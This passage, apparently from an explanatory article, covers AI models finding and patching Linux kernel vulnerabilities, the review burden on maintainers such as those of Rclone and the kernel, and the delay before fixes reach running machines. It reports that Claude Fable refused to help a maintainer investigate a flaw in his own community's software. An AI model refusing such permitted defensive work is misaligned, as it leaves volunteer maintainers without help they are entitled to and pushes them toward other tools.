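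When Anthropic first described the model's results, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. A head start for defenders reduces exposure only if the fixes reach running machines before attackers get a comparable model.

That may not take long, since TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy investigate a flaw in his own community's software, but he easily found another model that would. Volunteers like him seldom have access to the restricted models, although large companies depend on the volunteers' code. Early access would probably do more good if it went first to maintainers and to the distributions that prepare their fixes, because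 they can protect many operators at once.

### Do AI-written patches help?

AI models can now write kernel fixes in large numbers. OpenAI's October run produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws it validated, and a person checked every exploit and patch, according to OpenNET. Few of those flaws had a merged fix when OpenAI announced the results in November.

Checking is slow because models also make many mistakes. In Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, the company's engineers review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the problem, remove duplicates and reassess how serious it is. OpenAI warns that without this step, false alarms would add to a backlog that is already overwhelming maintainers. The maintainers still decide which patches to accept.

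Projects without such help have to do the checking themselves. Rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. Craig-Wood found something worth attention in about 75% of them, so he could not ignore them. They took up a huge amount of his time even though he used AI to sort them and draft fixes.

The kernel's reviewers are under the same pressure. Developers made a record 19,671 changes in the merge window for Linux 7.4, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). A merge window is the period of about two weeks when new code enters the kernel, so that is about 1,400 changes a day. In November one reviewer gave up work on the kernel's memory management because of the time wasted on poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps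 down from memory management duties*. The loss matters because mistakes in memory management can let one program reach another's data.

There are also signs of improvement. Torvalds credits AI-written fixes with most of the progress in a recent kernel version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. A report that comes with a good fix takes less of a maintainer's time than a report alone. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), Torvalds also thinks the worst of the flood may be over, though he said so only about a week after that record merge window.

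Even a perfect AI-written fix does little to shorten the patch gap, because the gap begins when the fix becomes public. The developers took nine days to fix Copy Fail. If an AI had written the fix in an hour, attackers could have started reading it almost nine days sooner, but the distributions would still have needed to notice it, adapt it and test it. Lohn and Jackson's model gave a similar result.

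AI would help more with the later steps. Copy Fail's fix took about a month to reach some older kernel branches, and only after a developer noticed that nobody was adapting it and did the work himself. A model could try to adapt each important fix to every supported branch on the day it appears, then test the resulting kernels on many kinds of hardware. A person would still have to approve the result, but could compare it with a fix that developers had already accepted, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar patch. Better automatic tests would also let operators notice faulty kernels sooner and install good ones faster.
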